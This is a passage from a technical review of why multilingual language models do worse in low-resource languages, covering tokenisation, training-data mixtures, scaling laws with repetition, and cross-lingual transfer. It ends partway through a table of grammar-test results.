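Giving every language the same amount of text should separate the two causes, but researchers first have to decide what counts as the same amount. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) use the byte premium, which is the size of a text in bytes divided by the size of its English translation. If 30 megabytes of a language hold the same content as 10 megabytes of English, that language has a byte premium of 3. Some languages have premiums of up to 5, so a corpus's size in bytes can greatly overstate its content.

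Arnett and Bergen compared languages grouped by type of grammar, not by how much text they have. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish build long words from many parts, each with its own meaning. Fusional languages, which they take to include English and Spanish, tend to pack several meanings into one part. Many agglutinative languages have little text, but some, such as Finnish and Korean, have plenty.

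In an analysis of 1,989 small models, each for a single language, perplexity was higher in agglutinative languages even though the number of training tokens was matched across languages. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better.

The tokenisers did not seem to cause the differences in perplexity. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same sentences, but languages that needed more tokens did not have higher perplexity. Perplexity was also no lower where the tokeniser split words at the boundaries between their meaningful parts.

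Arnett and Bergen then examined another collection of small models, whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium. Average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that unequal amounts of data explain most of the original gap.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. The two collections of models differed in languages, tokenisers and vocabulary sizes, as well as in the amount of training text. Any of these could have narrowed the gap. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the gap has gone. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would still appear in about one in 13 repeats of the experiment.

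Another problem is that perplexity depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Suppose a model gives a word a 1 in 100 chance of coming next. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 100. If it is two tokens, their chances multiply to 1 in 100, and the perplexity per token averages 10. The finer split looks better even though the prediction is equally good. Splitting could therefore make predictions worse without raising perplexity, which weakens the finding that the number of tokens made no difference.

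Translating the test sentences doesn't fully solve this. Poelman and colleagues give the example of a Spanish sentence that could be translated as either "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". The choice could decide whether the Spanish or the English model looks better.

They propose a cleaner experiment but have not run it. Two models for each language would share the same tokeniser, design and test. One would be trained on 10 megabytes of text, and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the byte premium.

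Poelman and colleagues also suggest that grammar itself may make prediction harder. Within words, about 2 different tokens can follow an English token on average, compared with about 7 for a Finnish token. If this makes Finnish harder to predict, equal data would not close the whole gap. They have not yet compared this measure with models' scores.

### Changing only the tokeniser

A more direct test is to train models on the same text with different tokenisers. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) did this in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, using a method that evens out token counts across languages. Before each merge, their program uses a small set of translated sentences to find the language that currently has the worst compression. It then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text rather than in the whole sample. With 30 languages, this cut the Gini coefficient for token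 counts from 0.064 to 0.007.

They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and scored them on up to 12 tests in 22 languages. The table shows average accuracy for some of these languages. The parity-aware tokeniser here is a hybrid that makes half of its merges in the ordinary way.

| Language | Ordinary tokeniser (%) | Parity-aware hybrid (%) | Random guessing (%) |
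|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Tamil | 31.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| Telugu | 32.7 | 33.5 | 30.0 |
| Hindi | 33.9 | 33.9 | 30.6 |
| Persian | 42.8 | 39.2 | 25.0 |
| German | 32.9 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| English | 43.0 | 44.2 | 35.5 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 22 languages and fell in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. The average rise was 0.2 points. Evening out the token counts therefore seems to do no harm, but these results are weak evidence that it brings no benefit. With the ordinary tokeniser, the models did no better than guessing in Bengali and Tamil, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

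Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained models with 54 tokenisers on the same mixture of 31 languages, keeping everything else fixed. They measured bits per byte, which is the model's uncertainty per byte of the original text. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokeniser, so this measure avoids the problem with using perplexity to compare tokenisers within one language.

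The choice of tokeniser changed the score in every language by more than chance variation between training runs. But 99.4% of the variation in scores was between languages, and only 0.6% was between tokenisers within a language. The 99.4% includes differences in script and grammar, so it does not measure the effect of scarce text.

A poor tokeniser harms languages with little training text most. Their scores varied more between tokenisers, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between a language's share of the text and how much its scores varied. Every language also did worse, on average, with tokenisers trained on samples that left it out.

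Giving those languages more of the vocabulary did not help. In five comparisons, Meister and colleagues gave 30 languages equal weight in the tokeniser's sample instead of weighting them by how much text they have. Each time, predictions for the 15 languages with the smallest shares got worse on average. In another test, they gave the largest shares to the languages with the least text. Tamil got the most, and its score worsened by 0.27 bits per byte. A Tamil character takes three bytes, so the model gave each correct character a probability about 1.7 times lower, on average.

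The researchers suspect that the models had too little text to learn how to use the added tokens. Tamil's score worsened only about half as much when there was enough training text for the model to see each document only once, instead of two or three times. In Meister's earlier tests, equal weighting produced more even token counts, so the tokeniser that makes prices fairest may not give the best accuracy.

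Part of the benefit of using fewer tokens arises because developers measure training in tokens. A model given a fixed number of tokens trains on more text if each token covers more of it. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for the amount of text, the link between better compression and better predictions was significant in only one of four estimates. This effect matters less for a rare language, because developers can usually train on all the text they have.

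### Translation experiments

Earlier work on translation also found that models perform well with an unbalanced tokeniser. In *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance*, Zhang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) trained tokenisers on 2 million sentences and varied the share in English, while keeping the translation models' training text the same.

Among languages in Latin script, quality dropped only for translation into Icelandic and Danish, and only when 99.999% of the sentences were English, which left 20 sentences in the other language. Quality dropped at lower shares of English for other scripts. Translation into Chinese got worse at 90%, when the tokeniser could not represent about a tenth of the Chinese tokens, and translation into Greek got worse at 99.9%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries instead of 5,000, the drops came at higher shares of English.

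Zhang and colleagues also varied the balance of languages in the tokeniser's sample and in the model's training text. Changing the tokeniser's balance moved the average translation score by up to 0.4 points out of 100, while changing the model's moved it by up to 1.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing languages in the tokeniser's training sample, whereas Meister and colleagues recommend starting from each language's natural share. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues trained their translation models on the smaller languages more often than their natural share, which gave the models more training on those languages' tokens.

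### Where the cuts fall

A tokeniser can also split words into fewer tokens without changing its vocabulary. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "policymakers" into p, olic, ym and akers, although its vocabulary contains both "policy" and "makers". In *When Every Token Counts*, Raj S, Suri and colleagues (2024) always chose the split with the fewest tokens, which reduced the number of tokens by 3–5% in languages such as Quechua and Zulu. In two small models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, accuracy rose by up to 4.3 points in Finnish, Indonesian and Turkish, while results in English were mixed. The largest gains were on small Indonesian tests, so some of the improvement may be chance.

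Tokenisers that cut words at grammatical boundaries may help for some reason other than the boundaries being correct. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) compares a Tagalog tokeniser that uses real boundaries with a control that uses scrambled ones. On one set of test sentences, the real boundaries raised the score by 1.49 points and the scrambled ones by 1.54, though the experiment was too noisy to rule out a small benefit from correct boundaries.

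### The effect depends on the task

In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) took a set of sentences in each of several dialects and regional varieties and divided the number of tokens by the number in the English translation. They then correlated this ratio with the scores of three models. A negative correlation in the table means that varieties with more tokens relative to English tended to have lower scores.

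| Task | Phi-3.5 (Microsoft) | Llama 3.2 (Meta) | Multilingual BERT (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage | −0.83 | −0.53 | −0.94 |
| Naming the topic of a text | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.61 |
| Identifying the dialect | +0.64 | −0.38 | +0.48 |

A model that finds answers in a passage has to mark exactly where each answer starts and ends, which may be harder when words are split into fragments. Dialects differ mostly in spelling and word endings, and small fragments may make these differences easier to detect. This would explain why more tokens were associated with better dialect identification in two of the models.

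These correlations also mix the effect of tokens with the effect of training data. The 24 varieties in the passage task come from only five languages, and 11 are varieties of English, so much of the correlation could come from English having far more training text than the others. When Kanjirangat and colleagues split the topic results by script and resources, the correlation for Phi-3.5 was positive in three of the four groups. These figures are unreliable because each group has only five to nine languages, but they don't support a general rule that more tokens mean worse results.

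### How much of the gap tokenisation can explain

When a tokeniser covers a language reasonably well, word splitting probably explains at most a few points of the 30-point gap. Evening out token counts raised the parity-aware models' average accuracy by 0.2 points, and Zhang and colleagues found that the balance of the training text mattered more than the balance of the tokeniser's sample. Tokenisation could matter much more for a script that the tokeniser barely covers, as it did for translation into Chinese.

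This estimate is uncertain because the controlled experiments used small models, and most of the languages those models were trained on have far more text than the African languages in AfriMMLU. A better test would be to train two large models on the same African-language text, one with a tokeniser that covers these languages well and one without, and compare their scores on AfriMMLU.

Splitting words into more tokens has a much more certain effect on cost than on accuracy, because users pay for each token. Doubling the number of tokens also roughly doubles the cost of training, because developers normally cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so there are twice as many sequences. Lundin and colleagues' estimate that the cost would quadruple is too high, because the work of comparing tokens with one another quadruples when a single sequence doubles in length, not when the number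 of sequences doubles.

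## What does pre-training do with a language's small share of the data?

Before pre-training starts, developers set the number of tokens the model will train on, because that number determines most of the cost. They then decide what share of those tokens each language gets, which can partly make up for a language's shortage of text or make it worse.

### How developers set the mixture

The simplest choice is natural proportions, where a language with 1% of the corpus gets 1% of the training tokens. Temperature sampling raises the shares of small languages. If p is a language's natural share and T is a number called the temperature, then

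new share = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all languages)

With T = 1, the shares stay natural. The higher T is, the closer they get to equal.

Neither method limits how often the model goes through the same text. *UniMax* proposes a method of the same name that does. It spreads the budget as evenly as possible without using any language's text more than N times, starting with the language that has the least:

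1. Divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.
2. If the current language can fill its part in N passes or fewer, give every remaining language an equal part and stop.
3. Otherwise, give it N passes through its text, subtract those tokens from the budget, and go on to the next language.

Suppose language A has 1,000 billion tokens of text, B has 10 billion and C has 0.1 billion, and the model trains on 100 billion tokens in total. At T = 2, each language's share of the training tokens is proportional to the square root of its number of tokens. The square roots are in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, so C gets 1/111 of the training tokens. That is about 0.9 billion tokens, or about nine passes through its text.

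| Method | A's share (%) | B's share (%) | C's share (%) | Passes through B | Passes through C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 90.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Temperature, T = 3.33 | 76.1 | 19.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 48 |
| UniMax, N = 1 | 89.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| UniMax, N = 5 | 49.75 | 49.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

With natural proportions, the model trains on only 10 million tokens of C and leaves 90% of C's text unused. A temperature of 3.33 gives C nearly 500 times as many tokens, but they come from going through the same text 48 times.

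Google's multilingual BERT used a temperature of 1.43, and mT5 used 3.33. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) used a temperature of 2 for the non-English languages in its 46-language model for classifying and searching text. In the first stage of training, Russian got 4.7% of the tokens and Yiddish 0.05%, a ratio of 94. A temperature of 2 makes each language's share proportional to the square root of the amount of text it has, so Russian probably had very roughly 9,000 times as much text as Yiddish.

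The shares can also differ from what developers intended. For the tokeniser experiments described earlier, Meister weighted each language by its amount of text in FineWeb2 but drew whole documents, so languages with long documents got extra text. Russian ended up with 54.2% of the non-English text, compared with 32.9% in FineWeb2.

### Too little text or too many repeats

The UniMax paper compared the three methods on mC4, where English has about 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, the language with the least. When languages were sampled in their natural proportions, loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on) was much higher in Yoruba than in English. Making the model larger did little to close the gap.

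With T = 3.33, the two larger models overfitted, memorising the Yoruba text and getting worse at predicting new Yoruba. The smallest of the three models showed no sign of this, the middle one a little, and the largest a lot. The smallest model also overfitted when the team trained it four times as long. UniMax closed the gap between the languages without overfitting.

On TyDi QA, a question-answering test in nine languages, the smallest model in the longer runs scored 81.2 with natural proportions, 82.8 with T = 3.33 and 83.1 with UniMax. English made up 47.7% of the training tokens with natural proportions and 1% with UniMax, but the largest model's English score was only about 1% better with natural proportions. UniMax also beat T = 3.33 on Swahili, even though it trained the model on less Swahili.

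These differences are small and may come partly from the tokenisers, since the team trained a separate one for each method. None of the nine languages has as little text as Yoruba. When the team varied N, the score was 82.2 with one pass, 81.5 with five and 81.8 with ten. These scores are too close to show that repeating text is harmful in general.

A share that works in a small trial can also fail in the full run. In the example above, T = 2 gives C nine passes with a budget of 100 billion tokens but 90 with 1,000 billion. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this difference in repetition as a reason small experiments often pick the wrong mixture for large models.

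### The ATLAS scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Most such laws come from English. To build one for many languages, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They used MADLAD-400, a corpus of more than 400 languages drawn from Common Crawl, and tested the models on 48 languages. The law is

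loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term falls as the number of parameters, N, rises, and the third falls as the effective data, D, rises. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the experiments.

Effective data is the amount of fresh text in the target language that would be as useful as everything the model has seen. It has three parts:

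D = S(target language) + sum of w × S(each of three other languages) + w × S(all remaining languages)

Each weight w sets how much a token in another language counts towards the target language. With a weight of 0.1, ten such tokens would count as one token in the target language. The three languages with their own weights are those that appeared most often alongside the target in the training mixtures.

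S is the saturation function, which discounts repeated text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on X tokens of it,

S = X, when X is at most U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(X/U − 1))) ÷ λ], when X is more than U

The constant λ controls how quickly repeats lose their value. As the number of repeats grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero and S approaches an upper limit of U × (1 + 1/λ).

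Longpre and colleagues do not report the value of λ. They use the same formula as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which fits it to 182 training runs on English text and estimates 1/λ at 15.4. That makes λ about 0.065 and the ceiling 16.4 times the unique text.

The table combines this value of λ with the 770 million unique tokens of Swahili in MADLAD-400. Its last column gives the third term of the law, B ÷ D^β, using the constants that Longpre and colleagues fitted to models trained only on Swahili.

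| Passes through the text | Tokens trained on (billions) | Effective tokens (billions) | Data term of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 38.5 | 12.1 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 77 | 12.6 | 0.58 |
| No limit | No limit | 12.6 | 0.58 |

The first four passes over the data help almost as much as the same amount of new text. Going from 50 passes to 100 doubles the training compute and adds about 4% to the effective data. Repetition can halve the data term, but the term would fall to 0.24 if Swahili had as much text as French has in MADLAD-400 (363 billion tokens). The Swahili constants are doubtful because the fitted value of E is zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict Swahili perfectly.

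### When repetition does harm

The saturation function can only level off, so it cannot represent a model that gets worse with more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded such cases when they fitted the formula. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of their repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text.

In comparisons with runs on fresh text, a token in the second pass over the data was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

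Larger models did best with fewer passes over a fixed corpus. On 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. This matches the overfitting that UniMax reported in its largest model.

Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that a model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens reaches its lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. For 1 billion tokens, it predicts 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. Swahili's 770 million tokens fall in between. If a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, about 5.4 passes over them would equal roughly 2.5 billion fresh tokens, a fifth of the ceiling in the table. A model trained only on Swahili would also have to be very small by current standards.

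Repetition might harm a multilingual model less, because most of its training text would be in other languages. Chai and Xiong trained only on standard English datasets, so they couldn't test this. They did find that training repeatedly on one block of text before moving to the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats through training. Developers can therefore avoid some of the harm by changing only the order of the training text.

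### How ATLAS compares languages

Longpre and colleagues used the law to work out how text and model size should grow together in models trained only on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi or Swahili. The curves were nearly parallel, so developers can apply roughly the same balance to all six languages.

Extra text helps some languages more than others. Within each fit, the exponents α and β are equal, which is enough to keep the best ratio of text to model size constant. But their shared value ranged from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, so doubling the effective data would cut the data term by about 36% in French but only 16% in Swahili.

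The Hindi and Swahili curves bent once the model had trained on all the available text in those languages, after which it needed more and more tokens for the same improvement. The largest models trained on about 4 million tokens per step for at least 30,000 steps. At that rate, the Swahili text lasts about 180 steps, so the whole run goes through it more than 160 times. It goes through the 7.9 billion unique Hindi tokens about 16 times.

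Training on many languages at once, or just using a tokeniser built for many languages, increased the computation needed to reach a given loss. The increase was largest for English, probably because it gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

Other languages' text clearly matters for predicting loss. In multilingual models, a version of the ATLAS law that counted only the target language's text explained 70% of the variation in loss, and adding the other languages raised this to 98%. An earlier law, from *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* by He, Benhaim and colleagues, under which loss in a language family depends only on that family's share of the mixture, explained 67%. On mixtures held back for testing, ATLAS explained 82% and the earlier law 70%.

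Newer laws may predict better still. In tests on ten languages, *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports mixtures that beat those chosen by simple rules or earlier laws. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a law for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Adding a term for repetition cut that law's error on a larger model from 0.316 to 0.173, further evidence that such laws should account for repetition.

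### Transfer scores

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much each language helps or hinders another. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on one language alone for 42 billion tokens, then counted how many tokens a model needed to reach the same loss in that language when half of its text was in a second one. With d = 42 billion and b for the two-language model's total,

transfer score = (2d − b) ÷ d

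The score is 0 if the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. It is 0.5 if the model needs 63 billion, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so most pairs interfered with each other. A score of −0.23 would mean that the mixed model needed about 12% more target-language text than a model trained on that language alone. Larger models showed less interference. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language.

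One language often helped another without getting as much help in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between language A's effect on language B and B's effect on A was −0.11. But related languages with the same script, such as French and Spanish, tended to help each other about equally.

The team measured scores directly only among ten languages, of which Hindi had the least text. They estimated the rest from the results of training an existing multilingual model further on one language. The scores for scarce languages are therefore the least certain, and a score based on 42 billion tokens is weak evidence about a language that has less than 1 billion.

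### The curse of multilinguality

The curse of multilinguality is the loss of quality in each language when a model of fixed size learns more of them. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of each, and added the number of languages, K, to the law:

loss = E + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

Here D is the number of tokens in the target language. The estimated values of φ and ψ are 0.11 and −0.04. If K quadruples, the model-size term grows by about 16%, because the languages compete for the same parameters. The data term shrinks by about 5%, because the languages help each other a little.

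To quadruple the number of languages without raising the loss in any of them, developers would need 2.74 times as much data in total and a model 1.4 times as large. Each language would then have 32% less text than before. The computation needed is proportional to data times model size, so it would increase by a factor of about 3.8, almost as much as the number of languages. For doubling the number of languages, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a summary also titled *ATLAS*, report 1.66 times the data and 1.18 times the model size.

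This version of the law does not account for repeated text. The mixture of 50 languages included Yoruba, Oromo and Bambara, which have far too little text to fill an equal share without many repeats. The figure of 2.74 is therefore a better guide for adding languages such as Czech or Thai than for adding scarce ones.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found almost no "curse of multilinguality", the decline in a model's performance in each language as it is trained on more languages. The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, kept English at 40%, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. With natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. With temperature sampling, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

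The two results are compatible. Under natural proportions, the 375 added languages bring very little text and take up little of the model's capacity, whereas with equal shares each added language competes for as much capacity as any other. The comparison also tracked only English, which kept its 40 billion tokens throughout, so it doesn't show what happened to the languages that shared the remaining tokens.

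The same researchers varied the English share in models trained on 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages was stable until English reached about 40%, then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even 60% English had no measurable effect on that loss. The harm therefore comes from English replacing tokens in other languages. Changing the order in which the languages appeared in training made no lasting difference.

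### Adapting a model or starting again

Developers who want a model for one language can train a new one on that language or continue pre-training a multilingual model on it. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 2 billion parameters. Their multilingual model had first been trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages, with each language's share set by UniMax.

The adapted model was better at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers cannot clearly explain why it catches up. The number of tokens needed to overtake the adapted model grows roughly as model size to the power of 0.65, so a model four times as large would need about 2.5 times as many.

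This crossover is practically unreachable for a scarce language. Reaching 144 billion tokens would take about 187 passes through the Swahili text in MADLAD-400 and 18 through the Hindi, compared with less than half a pass through the French. The crossover formula also leaves out the effect of repetition, and including it should favour the adapted model further. For languages like Swahili, it is therefore nearly always better to start from a multilingual model.

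Adapting an existing model does not remove the need for text, however. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compared Japanese models adapted from Llama and Qwen with models trained on large amounts of Japanese from the beginning. On translated maths and general-knowledge tests, scores rose with the total amount of training in any language. On questions about Japanese culture, scores rose with the amount of training in Japanese, and the adapted models had no cost advantage.

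For example, one team continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 on 210 billion Japanese tokens. Its score on one set of Japanese questions rose from 30.7 to 58.3, and its English hardly changed. Another adapted model's score on Japanese maths problems fell from 76.0 to 32.8. The trend lines fit only moderately well because teams built the models with different methods. Still, if the pattern holds for smaller languages, a model can learn maths for Swahili speakers from English text but will need Swahili text to learn much about Swahili culture.

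### What recent models give to languages other than English

Few developers publish the language shares of their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated them. They had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt and ran a language classifier on the output, assuming that a model writes in each language about as often as that language appeared in its training data. The table gives their estimates as percentages, and the last column covers everything outside the ten most common languages on the web.

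| Source | English | Chinese | Russian | French | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

The method is indirect, but its ranking of languages is similar to the one Meta published for Llama 2. The Llama 3.1 estimate also agrees with Longpre and colleagues, who note that only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were non-English.

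By these estimates, the mixtures make scarcity worse. English has 2.8 times as much text as all the "other languages" combined in Common Crawl and 54 times as much in Llama 3.1's mixture, so the gap became about 19 times wider for Llama 3.1. It became 3.6 times wider for Gemma 3. Some of the widening comes from cleaning and from sources outside the web, such as English textbooks, rather than from the choice of shares.

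Some developers give other languages much more, like the Apertus team with its 40%. The ModernELECTRA team reduced the share of English from 47.5% in the first stage to 29.8% in the third, but their 46 languages are mostly European or very widely spoken. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models released in November 2026, lists dedicated corpora for only three languages other than English: Arabic, French and Hindi. Arabic has 512 billion tokens in total. For twelve languages, including French, the developers also used the top tenth of FineWeb2, as ranked by a quality filter.

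Changing the mixture can also narrow the gap. With the UniMax shares that Longpre and colleagues used, English got 5% of the trillion tokens and Swahili got 0.72%. Swahili's share amounts to about nine passes through its text, equivalent to 5.7 billion fresh tokens under the saturation function. English then has about 9 times as much effective data as Swahili, compared with 3,600 times as much unique text. But the model sees less than 2% of the available English, which few companies would accept.

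In very large training runs, a tiny share of the tokens is enough to use all of a scarce language's text once. With the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus used, 0.005% would cover all the Swahili in MADLAD-400, and a larger share would only repeat it. French would need 2.4%, about 12 times its estimated share of Llama 3.1's training data. Developers' choice of shares can therefore leave much of the French text unused, while Swahili is limited mainly by how little text there is.

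## How far does learning from other languages make up the shortfall?

A model often does better in a language than the little text it has seen in that language would explain, because it also learns from text in other languages. This cross-lingual transfer is the main thing that counteracts amplification, because collection and cleaning can at best keep the text a language already has, and repeating that text soon stops helping. If each token in another language were worth only 1% of a Swahili token, a trillion of them would help as much as 10 billion Swahili tokens, which is 13 times as many as MADLAD-400 contains.

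The real value of a foreign token depends on what the model is learning. Reasoning transfers much better than grammar or facts do.

### How text in one language helps another

Learning transfers between languages most directly through shared tokens. English, Dutch and Afrikaans all have the word "water", so a tokeniser can use the same token for it in all three, and whatever a model learns about that token from English text also applies in Afrikaans.

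Models also represent different languages in similar ways internally. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used a logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate state into the words it would produce if it stopped there. When models wrote in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, the words that carried most of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English and only later in the target language.

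The training mixture seems to determine which language a model relies on internally. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 relied on English, while models trained on both Japanese and English leaned towards Japanese. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often reach the answer internally before they finish writing out the steps. This was common in high-resource languages and rarer in low-resource ones, but the internal path was similar in all 11 languages and close to the English one.

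There is also evidence that models use the same components for several languages. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) identified the attention heads (small components of a model) that mattered most for translation. Disabling ten of them also made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on Global-MMLU, which involves no translation. Disabling random heads in the same layers had a smaller effect.

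Models can also transfer what they learn between languages through text that mixes them, such as a page with a translation beside the original. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing such documents from the training data lowered the models' translation score by 56% and their score on answering questions across languages by less than 10%. Their results on understanding and reasoning hardly changed, so most transfer must happen in other ways.

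### Foreign text in "English" corpora

Some apparent transfer is ordinary learning from text in other languages that nobody noticed in the training data. Models trained on supposedly English corpora had done surprisingly well in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) looked for an explanation by running a language classifier over six English corpora. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages.

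They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most contained only foreign text, and a few had a translation next to the English. The classifier also mistook some English for foreign text, including 55 of the 200 lines from a corpus of stories.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on labelling parts of speech in about 50 languages. For the larger version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model whose training data was about 0.8% non-English, accuracy in a language had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the amount of training text in that language, but only about 0.30 with the language's similarity to English. They did not retrain a model on purely English text, so this doesn't prove that the foreign text caused the good results. But 0.8% of a corpus of billions of tokens is still millions of tokens, which is easily enough to matter.

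### The languages that gained least from multilingual BERT

In early tests, learning from other languages did not make up the shortfall for the languages with the least text. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, tested Google's multilingual BERT on finding the names of people, places and organisations in 99 languages. In 15 languages with mid-sized Wikipedias, it scored 91.3 on average, against 84.7 for an older method without BERT. In the four languages with the smallest Wikipedias, it scored 82.2, against 93.1 for the older method. It did worse than the older method in roughly the 30% of its languages with the smallest Wikipedias.

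One possible cause was that the model had to share its capacity among 104 languages. To check, Wu and Dredze trained BERT models on single languages and tried several settings for each. The table gives the best result.

| Language | Older method | Multilingual BERT | Single-language BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| Mongolian | 76.4 | 64.7 | 58.9 |
| Yoruba | 94.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 |

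The single-language models did no better, so sharing a model across languages wasn't the problem. Learning from other languages improved Mongolian results by about 6 points, but that didn't make up for having so little Mongolian text.

### Grammar and fluency

Wu and Dredze also tested whether a related language helps with grammar. They trained one BERT model on Afrikaans alone and another, with the same settings, on Afrikaans and Dutch. With Dutch added, the score for working out how the words in an Afrikaans sentence depend on each other rose from 80.1 to 81.7. Adding Lithuanian to Latvian raised the Latvian score by only 0.2 points. Dutch had over ten times as much text as Afrikaans, while Lithuanian had about as much as Latvian.

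A small model trained on one language can do surprisingly well on grammar. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) trained 1,154 models for 350 languages, each on a single language. The models had at most 125 million parameters and learned from at most the equivalent of 1 gigabyte of English text. They predicted text better than BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, in 32 of 46 languages. Even a program that predicts each token from only the one before it beat BLOOM in 20 of the 46.

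The team also used a grammar test from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) that covers 101 languages. Each question has two sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model must give the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Goldfish averaged 78.8% on 74 languages, slightly ahead of multilingual models from Google (78.0%) and Meta (77.4%) that had about eight times as many parameters. On reading comprehension, Goldfish scored 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

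Later work has partly changed this picture. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran the grammar test on much larger models. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, averaged 85.6% across all 101 languages. The Goldfish average leaves out 27 of these languages, which are probably among the hardest, so Gemma 4 very likely does better than the Goldfish models.

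*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder point of grammar in 33 languages, the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. "She doesn't drink milk anymore" is correct, but "she drinks milk anymore" is not. The table gives accuracy in five of the languages.

| Language | Goldfish, 100 MB of text (%) | Goldfish, 1 GB of text (%) | Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters (%) | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters (%) |
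|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 92.9 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
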